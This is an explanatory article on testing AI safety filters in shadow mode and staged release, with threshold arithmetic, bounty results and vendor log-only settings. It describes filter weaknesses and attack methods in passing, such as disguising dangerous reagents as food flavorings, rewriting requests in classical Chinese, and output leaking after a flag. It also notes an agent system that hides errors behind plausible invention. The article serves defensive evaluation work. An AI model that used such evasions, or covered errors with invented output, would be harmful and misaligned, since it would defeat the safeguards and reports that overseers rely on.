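# Testing new AI safety filters on live traffic before full release

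## How a safety filter works in a live service and the stages of its release

A safety classifier, or safety filter, is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for signs of harm. When the score is high enough, the service responds, for example by refusing the request, warning the user or handing the conversation to a weaker model. Training a model to decline dangerous requests is not enough, because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents therefore put filters around their models as well.

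No laboratory test fully predicts how a new filter will treat real users, so developers tend to release one in stages. The filter first runs silently on live traffic, then takes effect on a small share of it, and finally takes effect for everyone. During the silent stage, harmful exchanges that the filter could have stopped go through, and once it takes effect, its mistakes affect people who did nothing wrong. It is hard to decide how much of either harm to accept in exchange for feedback from real use.

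### Where the filter sits

Most filters are language models that are small compared with the model they guard. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of filters, made from Claude models, that run in parallel and each check for one kind of policy violation.

A filter can check the request before the model sees it, the answer before the user sees it, or both. The ride-hailing company Uber does both for its customer-facing AI agents. The conversation has to wait for each check, so Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues require nine in ten checks to finish within 100 milliseconds (*Persona Guardrail*, 2026). Their filter outputs a single word, allow or block.

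Chatbots display answers while still producing them, so users can see harmful text before an answer is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter trained to estimate, after every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the full answer will be harmful. The service cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a set level.

Checking the request and the answer separately leaves a gap. An attacker can tell the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looks like cooking advice on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed much of this gap with an "exchange" filter, which scores the answer together with the request that led to it. Paid attackers found 13 serious holes in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange filter, about half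 the rate, though the counts are small. The exchange filter also cost about 50% more to run, so the team then put a cheaper filter in front of it and sent it only the exchanges that the first filter found suspicious.

### What follows a flag

A safety filter flags content, but the service's response to a flag is a separate decision, which largely determines how much harm a mistake causes.

The bluntest response is to block the exchange, so that the user gets a refusal or the answer stops midway. A milder response is to fall back to another model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fallback for Claude Fable 5 in which the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request. Anthropic can also leave the model in place and add to its system prompt, the standing instructions for how it should behave. Repeated violations can lead to a warning or account closure.

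A flag can also lead only to a review by a person or another automated system, and the user may never know. A false alarm then takes staff time and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy, but it doesn't deny anyone an answer as a wrong block would. A developer can therefore tolerate many more false alarms from a filter that feeds a review queue than from one that refuses requests.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

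An invented example helps with the vocabulary. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, an exchange being one request with its answer, and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all traffic that is harmful, is then 0.001%, or one exchange in 100,000. Suppose also that the filter flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones. A day looks like this:

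| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All exchanges | about 5,095 | about 9,994,905 | 10,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter flags, here 95%. The 5 harmful exchanges it misses are false negatives. The 5,000 or so harmless exchanges it flags are false positives, and the false positive rate is their share of all harmless exchanges, 0.05%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly, which is about 0.051%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, which is 95 out of 5,095, or about 1.9%.

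So about 98 of every 100 flags from a filter with seemingly excellent error rates are wrong, even when the filter is working as designed. There are almost 100,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, and even a tiny error rate on that many exchanges produces far more false flags than true ones. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because this filter is right about 99.95% of the time, while a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

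The flag rate can also barely change when the filter stops catching harmful exchanges. If the filter suddenly missed all 100 harmful exchanges but produced as many false alarms as before, the flag rate would fall from 0.051% to 0.050%, and probably nobody watching the dashboard would notice. Pal and colleagues make the same distinction at Uber. Staff can use block rates, and disagreements between an old and a new version of the filter, to choose which cases to examine, but measuring error rates requires cases for which somebody has independently established the right answer.

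All these numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter flags an exchange. If lowering the threshold raises recall from 95% to 99% and the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%, the filter catches four more harmful exchanges a day but wrongly flags 45,000 more harmless ones, over 11,000 for each extra catch. That might be a fair trade for stopping help with a biological weapon, but clearly not for stopping insulting limericks. Anthropic makes this trade on purpose in high-risk areas. Its filter blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin.

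The example treats every exchange as plainly harmful or plainly harmless, which is simpler than real traffic. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Breaking into a network can be a crime or a routine security test, depending on who does it and with whose permission, and the text of a request may not show either. Some of what a team counts as error is disagreement about where to draw the line between harmful and harmless requests.

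### Why tests before release fall short

A filter can do well on test prompts whose correct labels are known and still make mistakes on live traffic. Anthropic found this with a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. On hundreds of synthetic prompts, the filter detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones. When Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude traffic, it flagged people who were discussing the news, because events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the headlines. Real conversations were often harder to classify than the synthetic prompts, which were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Anthropic still judged that the filter worked well, and it caught the company's own red-teamers (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), who did not know it was running.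 Anthropic's account gives no error rate for live traffic, so the difference between the filter's test and live performance is unknown.

If a filter raises no false flags on 300 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be about 1%. (As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound is three divided by the number of trials.) At that rate, the filter would raise 100,000 false flags a day on the invented service. Supporting a figure of 0.05% would require testing some 6,000 harmless prompts without a single false flag, and those prompts would have to resemble what users really type.

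Harmful examples are harder still to collect. A random draw of 10,000 exchanges from the invented service would contain, on average, 0.1 harmful ones. Test writers therefore compose harmful prompts or borrow them from public collections, which makes harmful messages far more common in the test set than in live traffic. Pal and colleagues measured a precision of 96.3% on a set in which close to half the messages deserved blocking, and the filter wrongly blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones. At the same rate, the invented service would have about 360,000 false flags a day and 95 correct ones, a precision below 0.03%. Uber itself has a much milder version of this problem, because its filter also blocks off-topic requests, which are presumably far more common than dangerous ones, and in production it wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages.

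Another weakness of public collections is that a filter can do well on them by matching familiar wording. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on published prompts and on 145 new ones that wrapped requests in professional language. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the published prompts, with 91.0% correct, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 145 prompts in one style, but a 57-point drop is too large to be chance. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points, though it scored lower than Qwen3Guard-8B on the published prompts.

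Attackers also adapt to whatever the filter blocks. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that the filter run by the security company Sangfor encounters new attack variants within days. Some put a familiar harm into an unfamiliar form, such as a request rewritten in classical Chinese. Others look ordinary but involve a harm the filter has not learned to detect, such as help with running a gambling operation. A test set fixed before launch will tend to miss both kinds.

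Developers can test a new filter on recorded traffic, which contains realistic requests in realistic proportions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes a similar test for models, in which the model awaiting release generates the next reply in past conversations that have had identifying details removed. Recorded traffic cannot show how people react when the new filter blocks them, because the filter was not running when those conversations took place.

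### The stages of a release

The usual sequence adds realism and risk together. Each stage answers a question that the one before it could not.

| Stage | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The filter scores prepared or recorded exchanges, away from the live service. | Does it separate known harm from known harmless use well enough to be worth trying? |
| Shadow mode | The filter scores live traffic, and the service records the verdicts without acting on them. | How often would it flag real users, and over what? |
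| Canary release | The service acts on the verdicts for a small share of traffic. | What breaks, and who complains, once people feel the filter? |
| Ramp | The share grows on a schedule. | Do the canary's results hold at larger volumes and for other users? |
| Full enforcement | The service acts on the verdicts everywhere. | Is the cost tolerable across the whole service? |
| Monitoring | Staff keep measuring for as long as the filter runs. | Does it still work now that users, attackers and the model have changed? |

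Uber follows nearly this order. A new version of its filter policy must first pass offline tests on three pools: unambiguous cases, attacks and borderline cases, and production samples. After a human review, it runs in shadow mode on sampled traffic, then with limited enforcement, then with full enforcement. The same frozen version goes through every stage, so Uber releases exactly what it tested. If results worsen at any point, the team rolls back to the previous version.

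*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes how the payment company PayPal sets the stage of its pilot programs with a switch that has three settings: off, shadow and authoritative. PayPal's system controls spending and access to models, not harm, but the reason for the shadow setting also applies to safety filters, because a rule that an administrator turns on directly can start blocking people before anyone has seen what it does.

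Shadow mode does not test the part of the service that acts on the filter's verdicts. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack their filter, one apparently complete break came from a fault in that part. The filter had correctly flagged the answer, but the service delivered up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Such faults appear only when the service acts on flags, which is one reason to run a canary.

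The canary comes from ordinary software engineering. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment that engineers evaluate before going further, by comparing the part of the service that has the change with the part that does not. If a fault makes 20% of requests fail, but only 5% of traffic receives the change, the failures amount to 1% of all traffic. For most software, limiting the change this way has almost no downside, because the old version still works for the remaining traffic. With a safety filter, the old version may be letting harmful exchanges through. On the invented service, a 5% canary wrongly flags about 250 harmless exchanges a day, compared with 5,000 at full release, but it also stops only about 5 harmful ones instead of 95. The other 90 go through unless an older safeguard catches them.

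### Releasing a filter in steps and releasing a model in steps

People use "staged deployment" for both the gradual release of a filter and the gradual release of a model. In a filter release, the model is typically already in use, and the company increases the share of traffic on which the filter acts. In a model release, the company gives more people access over time, but the model's filters can run at full strength for all users from the first day.

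A slow filter release leaves part of the public using a model with weaker protection, while a slow model release inconveniences people or denies them a benefit but gives attackers without access nothing to work with. Withdrawing a filter restores the previous rules, often without users noticing, whereas withdrawing a model takes away something customers may have built on.

Evidence from one practice also transfers poorly to the other. The first vetted partners ask mostly professional questions and have little reason to attack the filter, so a month without problems among them is weak evidence about false positives among the general public and almost no evidence about jailbreaks. A company can also launch a model widely behind a deliberately broad filter and narrow the filter later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this approach for a model that began with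 almost all biology queries blocked, so the early burden fell mainly on legitimate users.

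## From offline calibration to a silent run on live traffic

Before a new filter scores any live traffic, its developers choose a threshold using recorded chats, pay people to attack the filter and, ideally, write down what it has to achieve. Anthropic has published numbers for most of these steps for its filter that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues paid for attacks on four successive designs of the filter, then ran the last one silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month.

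### Choosing a threshold on recorded chats

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Presumably hardly any of them concern weapons of mass destruction, so nearly every flag a weapons filter raises there is a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their earlier designs to flag 0.1% of WildChat. To do this, a team scores every chat, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and puts the threshold where one chat in a thousand lies above it. With 100,000 chats, the threshold is about the 100th highest score. With 10,000 chats, only 10 would lie above the threshold, so few that the true flag rate could easily be 0.05% or 0.18%.

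In one design with two filters in sequence, the 0.1% rule applied only to the second, which makes the final decision. The first filter refuses nothing itself, so the team could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. At that threshold, about 10% of traffic went on to the second filter.

Fixing the flag rate in this way means accepting whatever recall results. Sharma and colleagues instead set limits on false positives and looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within them. For multi-turn WildChat conversations, the filters could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points over that of the unguarded model. For single-turn WildChat requests, the limit was 5%.

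Google DeepMind puts a price on each kind of error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The filters are probes, meaning small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. The team picks the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a validation set:

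weighted error = (50 × false positive rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × false negative rate on attacks) / 55

One percentage point of false positives thus counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. This protects ordinary users less than it appears to, because the formula weighs rates and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks. On the invented service from the previous section, with 10 million exchanges a day and 100 harmful ones, one point of false positives is about 100,000 wrong flags, while ten points of missed attacks is 10 exchanges. Under the formula, stopping one more attack is therefore worth up to 10,000 wrong flags. Anyone who sets such weights should do this conversion for their own traffic.

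### Attacking the filter

Ordinary chats don't test the filter against people who are trying to get past it, so the next step is red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues gave paid attackers eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack method as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it drew out at least half as much harmful detail as an unguarded model would give.

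The first design checked requests and answers separately, the second used the exchange filter, and the third used the cascade of two filters. The fourth, the production system, first screens exchanges with a probe that uses almost no compute. If the probe flags an exchange, a larger filter scores it too, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the larger filter's (45%).

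| Design | Model it guarded | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange filter | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The rates fall steadily, but they are based on very few vulnerabilities. At the last generation's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The guarded models also differed, and the team changed the questions and the bounty rules along the way. The production system is probably harder to break than the last generation, but these numbers can't show that it is harder to break than the cascade.

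The results also depend on who attacks the cascade. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on all the questions, but experts outside the program found some using substantial effort and automated tools.

Attack results mean little without the filter's refusal rate, because a filter that refuses a large share of traffic should be hard to get past. Sharma and colleagues reported that red-teamers spent over 3,000 hours on their prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

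### Writing down the pass marks

The people who decide whether a filter has passed its silent run are usually the people who built it. They want it to succeed, and they can analyze a month of live data in many ways that would lead them to conclude it did. They can guard against this by deciding what counts as success before they look at the data.

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, did this for a small tool. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of AI agents that writes daily digests, and built an automated checker for cases where the system hides an internal error behind plausible invention. The checker doesn't look for harmful content, and the system is tiny next to Claude or Gemini, but the decision to switch it on is of the same kind. Before reading the data from the silent run, Wu wrote down three conditions:

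- No systematic false alarm, meaning one that recurs daily or across several sources, remains unfixed.
- The checker has made at least one confirmed catch, or it has raised no alarms at all during the window.
- On days without alarms it costs practically nothing to run.

A checker that had stopped working would meet all three pass marks, because it would raise no false alarms, have a clean window and cost nothing. Wu accepted this risk on the grounds that a quiet checker does no damage when switched on and can be switched off again by changing one setting. That is reasonable for a tool that mainly alerts its owner. But a filter meant to stop weapons advice should have at least one pass mark that only a working filter can meet, such as catching known harmful test exchanges that staff send through the live service. Anthropic had this kind of evidence when its nuclear filter caught red-teamers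 who did not know it was running.

For the invented service, a set of pass marks might look like this:

- Over four full weeks, the filter flags no more than 0.06% of exchanges.
- It flags no more than 0.3% in any one language or product that has over 10,000 exchanges a day.
- It catches at least 95 of 100 known harmful test exchanges. (Even then, its true recall on such exchanges could be as low as about 89%.)
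- Nine in ten checks finish within 100 milliseconds.

The team should also write down what happens after a failure. If staff adjust the threshold to fit data from the silent run, they can no longer use that data to test the new threshold, and the four weeks start again. A rule for emergencies is also useful, in case the log shows someone getting serious help with a weapon while the filter is set to take no action.

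### Copying the traffic and comparing verdicts

During the silent run, the service answers each user as before and sends a copy of the exchange to the new filter. The copies can wait in a queue so that users notice no delay, or they can take the route an enforcing filter would use, which also tests the filter's speed. A filter that reads a model's internal activations, like the probes at Anthropic and Google, has to run alongside the live model unless the service reruns the model on the saved text, because the text doesn't contain those activations.

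The log should contain the filter's score as well as its verdict, so that staff can later work out what any other threshold would have flagged. It should also record the filter's version, the language, the product, the length of the prompt and which exchanges belong to the same conversation.

Most services already have an older filter, and comparing the two filters' decisions is often more useful than measuring the new one's flag rate. Suppose the old filter flags 7,300 exchanges a day, the new one flags 5,000, and 3,000 of these are flagged by both. The total falls by only 2,300, but 6,300 decisions change. The new filter would block 2,000 exchanges that now go through and allow 4,300 that the old one blocks. Some of those 4,300 are the old filter's mistakes, and some may be harmful exchanges that the new filter misses. Staff have to read and label a sample to find out, and estimating true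 error rates from that sample takes some care.

An older filter that is still blocking also distorts the test. It cuts some answers off partway, so the new filter scores the request with a partial answer and may reach a different verdict than it would have with the full one.

The silent run should last for weeks because traffic changes with the news, the school calendar and the working week. On the invented service, one day gives about 5,000 flags, which is enough to estimate the overall flag rate to within about 3%, but only for that day's traffic.

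The harm allowed during those weeks depends on whether another filter is already protecting users. If the invented service has no other filter, a silent run of 31 days lets through about 2,900 harmful exchanges that the new filter would have flagged. If an older filter already catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges a day, and the new one would catch those and five more, the figure is about 155. A long silent run is therefore much easier to justify for a replacement filter than for a first one.

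### Anthropic's silent month

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic's production system scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that went to the larger filter ended in a flag. Cunningham and colleagues give these figures for the four designs:

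| Design | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production queries refused | Refusals per 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5,000 |

For the production system, "refused" means that it would have refused the query had it been enforcing.

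Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system requires roughly 1% extra computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The same summary reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this claim is much weaker than it looks.

The 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things. Sharma and colleagues compared how often the model refused with and without a filter on 5,000 recorded conversations from Claude.ai. The difference was 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. Their filter covered only chemical weapons, and they counted conversations, each of which can contain many queries. The 0.05% is a share of queries from a month of live traffic, for a filter that covers four kinds of weapons.

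Sharma and colleagues also built a version of the 2025 filter for all four kinds of weapons, and its false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The fall is 97% when measured against that filter, but only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own last-generation system, which also covers all four and refused 0.073%.

Much of the apparent improvement had therefore already happened within the old design. A higher threshold may explain part of it, because the newer work aimed for 0.1% of WildChat while the 2025 limits were far looser. Raising a threshold reduces refusals but also lowers recall, and the published numbers do not separate this effect from the effects of better training or the change of unit.

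The production system also refuses more queries than the two earlier designs. It refuses about 39% more than the cascade, which is 1,400 extra refusals on 10 million queries. Many companies would accept this because the system costs an eighth as much to run and may be harder to break.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are probably close, because real requests for weapons advice are so rare, but a silent run without labels can't confirm that they are.

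An average flag rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger filters did. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and all the flags were on those queries, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean that scientists lost 5% of their answers. December is also an unrepresentative month for measuring this, since students and laboratories presumably ask fewer questions over the holidays.

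The table also shows how well WildChat predicts refusal rates on live traffic. The last-generation filter and the exchange filter both had thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries, respectively. The public sample gave the right order of magnitude but overstated the live rate by a factor of 1.4 for the last-generation filter and 2.6 for the exchange filter. It is accurate enough for setting a starting threshold, but too rough for forecasting how many users a filter will block.

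### When live traffic differs from the training data

WildChat and Anthropic's traffic both consist of chats, but the gap between two datasets can be much wider. Kramár and colleagues, for example, trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made these by adding whole libraries of code before or after real users' coding requests, with personal details removed. They hid cyberattack requests in long prompts in a similar way.

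| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages its score over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average ("attention" probe) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Uses the highest scores anywhere in the prompt | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Uses the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

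The five probes performed similarly on short harmless prompts. On long prompts, the averaging probes missed nearly every attack, because a short attack barely changes an average over 900,000 tokens. A probe that used the highest scores instead raised too many false alarms, presumably because some harmless token in so long a text will almost always score high. Training on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the resources. Averaging over short stretches of text worked nearly as well without training on long prompts, and the team chose that design for its further experiments.

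A silent run would expose a probe that wrongly flags long prompts, but not one that misses long attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were very long, a probe that wrongly flagged 82% of them would add 0.08 percentage points to the flag rate, more than the entire flag rate of Anthropic's production system. Staff would notice this at once, at least if they sorted flags by prompt length. A probe that missed 99% of long attacks would flag hardly any long prompts, so it would look like the better filter on the dashboard.

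For ordinary prompts too, Kramár and colleagues made their test data differ from the data they used for training and setting thresholds. They trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another, and they set thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding before testing on coding prompts. A developer with several products can do the same with little extra work. This approximates the move to live traffic, though the team constructed the long prompts itself, and real users may write very different ones.

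### What a quiet window proves

Wu's checker raised a false alarm on its first production run. One of its rules checked for repeated filler text, a sign of an empty report, but it also matched a star rating that about ten sources legitimately repeated. The alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day, before the registered window of 30 June to 25 July 2026. The checker raised no alarms in those 26 days.

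The silent run proved worthwhile on its first day, before the official test had started. The 26 quiet days that followed are useful but limited evidence about false alarms, since a checker that raised one every nine days on average would still have about a 5% chance of staying quiet that long.

The quiet days are very weak evidence that the checker can catch anything. Suppose the system produces one detectable failure a year. A checker that catches 95% of such failures would stay silent for 26 days about 93% of the time, and a broken checker would always stay silent, so silence hardly helps to tell them apart.

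In Wu's offline tests, the checker caught all six known failures. Each failure got through when Wu switched off the rule that had caught it, which shows that the rules were responsible for the catches. The checker caught none of four failures of new kinds. By Wu's count, 16 of the 24 past incidents in the system left nothing in the output that this kind of checker could read.

A large service like the invented one should produce about 210 flags an hour, so a single hour with none would show that the filter was broken. But about 98% of those flags are false, and a filter can go on producing them after it has stopped catching harm. The equivalent of Wu's quiet window is therefore a month with thousands of flags and no confirmed catch. Whether that is good or bad news depends on how many catches the team expected, so the team should write that number down in advance.

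The move to enforcement went less smoothly than the quiet window suggested. Wu tested the switch before using it and found that it did not work. The program that started the checker never loaded the file containing the setting, so the checker would have stayed in silent mode whatever the file said. Wu also found that automated tests had been writing invented failures into the checker's log for about two months. On the first day of enforcement, the alarms were meant to lower the system's quality scores, but the program added them after it had prepared the material for scoring, so they had no effect. The daily report wrongly stated that the checker was affecting the scores. An audit found the fault that day.

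Twelve days of data from the enforcing period followed, again with no alarms. Precision was therefore zero divided by zero, and Wu reported it as undefined. A rule written in advance forbade calling it 100%. Wu fixed the rules for analyzing this period on 31 July, before reading the data but five days after enforcement began.

### Log-only settings in commercial products

Companies that buy their filters can often run them silently too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) introduced a "detect mode" for the filters that Amazon's cloud business sells. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the customer sets the filter's action to "none", and the service then reports what it detects but blocks nothing. In its example, a violence filter runs at the highest strength,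 which would block even content detected with low confidence. A customer who finds that too strict can lower the strength, test again, and only then change the action to "block".

AWS also has a separate interface that never blocks. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and lets the customer decide how to respond. This suits a silent run well because a customer who keeps the scores can test many thresholds on the same traffic.

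Microsoft is more restrictive. Its *Configure content filters* requires customers to get approval before using the "Annotate only" setting for the four main categories of harm (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm), presumably because a filter in this mode protects nobody. By default the service blocks content of medium or high severity, but it can also return labels for severity levels that it doesn't block. Customers without approval can therefore count how many exchanges a stricter setting would stop while keeping their present one in force. For a stricter filter, this is the safest kind of silent run, because nobody loses any protection during the test.

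The internet company Cloudflare runs a gateway that sits between an application and its AI models. Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails* describes three options for each category of harm, "flag", "ignore" and "block". The gateway logs every request, including those that pass. In Cloudflare's firewall product, a customer's rules can block a request, challenge it or only log it, according to *Unsafe and custom topic detection*. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes an "Inspect only" setting.

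Turning on blocking can also change what happens when the filter fails. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* warns that once a customer sets any category to "block", the gateway also blocks every request for which the filter returns no answer. A customer could run in flag-only mode for a month, see an acceptable flag rate, switch to blocking, and then lose all traffic the first time the filter goes down. Cloudflare also reserves the right to replace the model behind the filter, currently Llama Guard 3 8B, and a threshold that worked with one model may not work with the next. Log-only rules can disrupt the service too, and one set off an outage at Cloudflare.

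### What a silent run cannot show

A silent run doesn't show how users will react to being blocked. Once the filter is enforced, a chemist whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it three times, complain, or move to a competitor. The silent log contains one flag for that chemist, while the enforcing filter might produce four. The number of people or conversations flagged is therefore a better forecast of the problems blocking will cause than the number of flagged exchanges, though it still doesn't predict what those people will do.

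The log can also overstate how many blocks enforcement would produce. In a silent run, a flagged conversation continues, and a filter that takes earlier turns into account may flag every later turn because the suspicious material is still there. If it first flags the fourth of ten turns, the log could show seven flags where enforcement would have produced one block. Staff can remove this double counting by counting only the first flag in each conversation, but they still can't know how the conversation would have gone after a block. The user might have dropped the subject or explained a legitimate purpose, or an older model might have taken over and given a worse answer.

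Attackers have no reason to change their methods during a silent run, because the new filter isn't stopping them. The recall measured then will probably fall once they start trying to get past the filter. In tests of Anthropic's production system, people who could see when they were blocked took 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability. At Google, the probe the team selected missed about 9% of short attack prompts in their plain form and 42% after another model rewrote them as disguised requests.

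## Estimating a filter's errors from live traffic

After a silent run, a team knows how often the filter flags live traffic, but not how many of those flags are wrong or how many harmful exchanges it misses. To find out, people or other AI systems have to read samples of exchanges and label them harmful or harmless. For the invented service with 10 million exchanges a day, a few hundred labels are enough to estimate the false positives, but estimating the misses could take millions.

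### What the flag rate leaves out

The flag rate depends on three quantities that the team doesn't know:

flag rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

On the hypothetical service, the flag rate is about 0.051%. Nearly all of the flags are false positives, so the rate would barely change if the filter stopped catching harmful traffic. A perfect filter would have the same flag rate on a service where 0.051% of the traffic was harmful.

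The flag rate puts a ceiling on the false positive rate, because a filter can't have more false positives than flags. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% in their silent month, so their filter's false positive rate on that traffic was at most roughly 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't limit how much harm the filter could have missed. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that a filter passes the harmful traffic it misses, so the amount missed doesn't change the number of blocks.

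Changes in the flag rate are also hard to interpret. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, give the example of a social network that removes more hate speech than before. Users may be posting more of it, the network may be searching for it more thoroughly, or its policy may have changed.

### Counting false positives

The invented service flags about 5,095 exchanges a day. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 500 and judge nine harmful. That puts precision at 1.8%, with a 95% range of about 0.8% to 3.4%. The other flags are false positives, about 4,920 to 5,050 a day. Dividing that by the almost 10 million harmless exchanges gives a false positive rate of 0.049% to 0.051%, which is precise enough for any decision about the filter.

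The same 500 labels give a much rougher estimate of how many harmful exchanges the filter catches each day, from about 40 to 170. A team that needs this number, for example to calculate recall, has to read many more flags. Reading all of a day's flags would take about 85 hours at a minute each.

The sample of flags has to be random, because flags that users complained about will be mostly false positives, and flags with the highest scores will include too many true positives.

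Before release there is no live traffic to draw flags from, so a team tests the filter on harmless exchanges and hopes it flags none. If the filter wrongly flags a share p of harmless exchanges, the chance of seeing no flags among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The earlier rule of thumb, known as the rule of three, comes from this calculation, as does its figure of 6,000 harmless exchanges for a rate of 0.05%.

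Good filters often fail this test. A filter with a true false-flag rate of 0.02% would process 6,000 exchanges without a false flag only about 30% of the time. A larger test that allows some errors is fairer. If up to eight false flags were allowed in 30,000 exchanges, the same filter would pass about 85% of the time, while a filter with a rate of 0.05% would pass about 4% of the time.

Once the filter has scored live traffic, it is better to label the exchanges it flagged than to spread 6,000 labels over all the traffic, because only about three of those labels would go to flagged exchanges.

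Teams should publish the number of trials along with the result, whichever test they use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report such results and warns that a 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish that the count was zero. For example, one false flag in 300 rounds to 0%.

### Looking for missed harm

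To calculate recall, the team also needs to know how many harmful exchanges the filter missed. On the invented service, these are 5 among almost 10 million unflagged exchanges a day, or one in two million. By the rule of three, reviewers must label about 6 million randomly chosen unflagged exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. At a minute per label, this takes 100,000 hours. If all the labels came from a single day, about 4.5 million would be enough, because reviewers would be reading nearly half of that day's traffic.

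A smaller sample with no misses is very weak evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a method for calculating how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible rates of harm. For the invented service, finding no misses in 100,000 randomly sampled and labeled exchanges multiplies the odds that the filter misses ten exchanges a day, rather than five, by about 0.95. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of ten at 49%. Finding exactly one miss would instead multiply the odds by about 1.9.

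Kaur's argument also implies that a clean result is strong evidence when harm is common. Above a harm rate of about 0.13%, a clean run of 520 prompts is generally more informative than a single failure. A filter for insults or off-topic requests may well be in that range, where its owners can measure misses with ordinary random samples. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) similarly argues that random sampling can work well for estimating a classifier's overall accuracy but becomes impractical for estimating recall when the harmful class is very rare.

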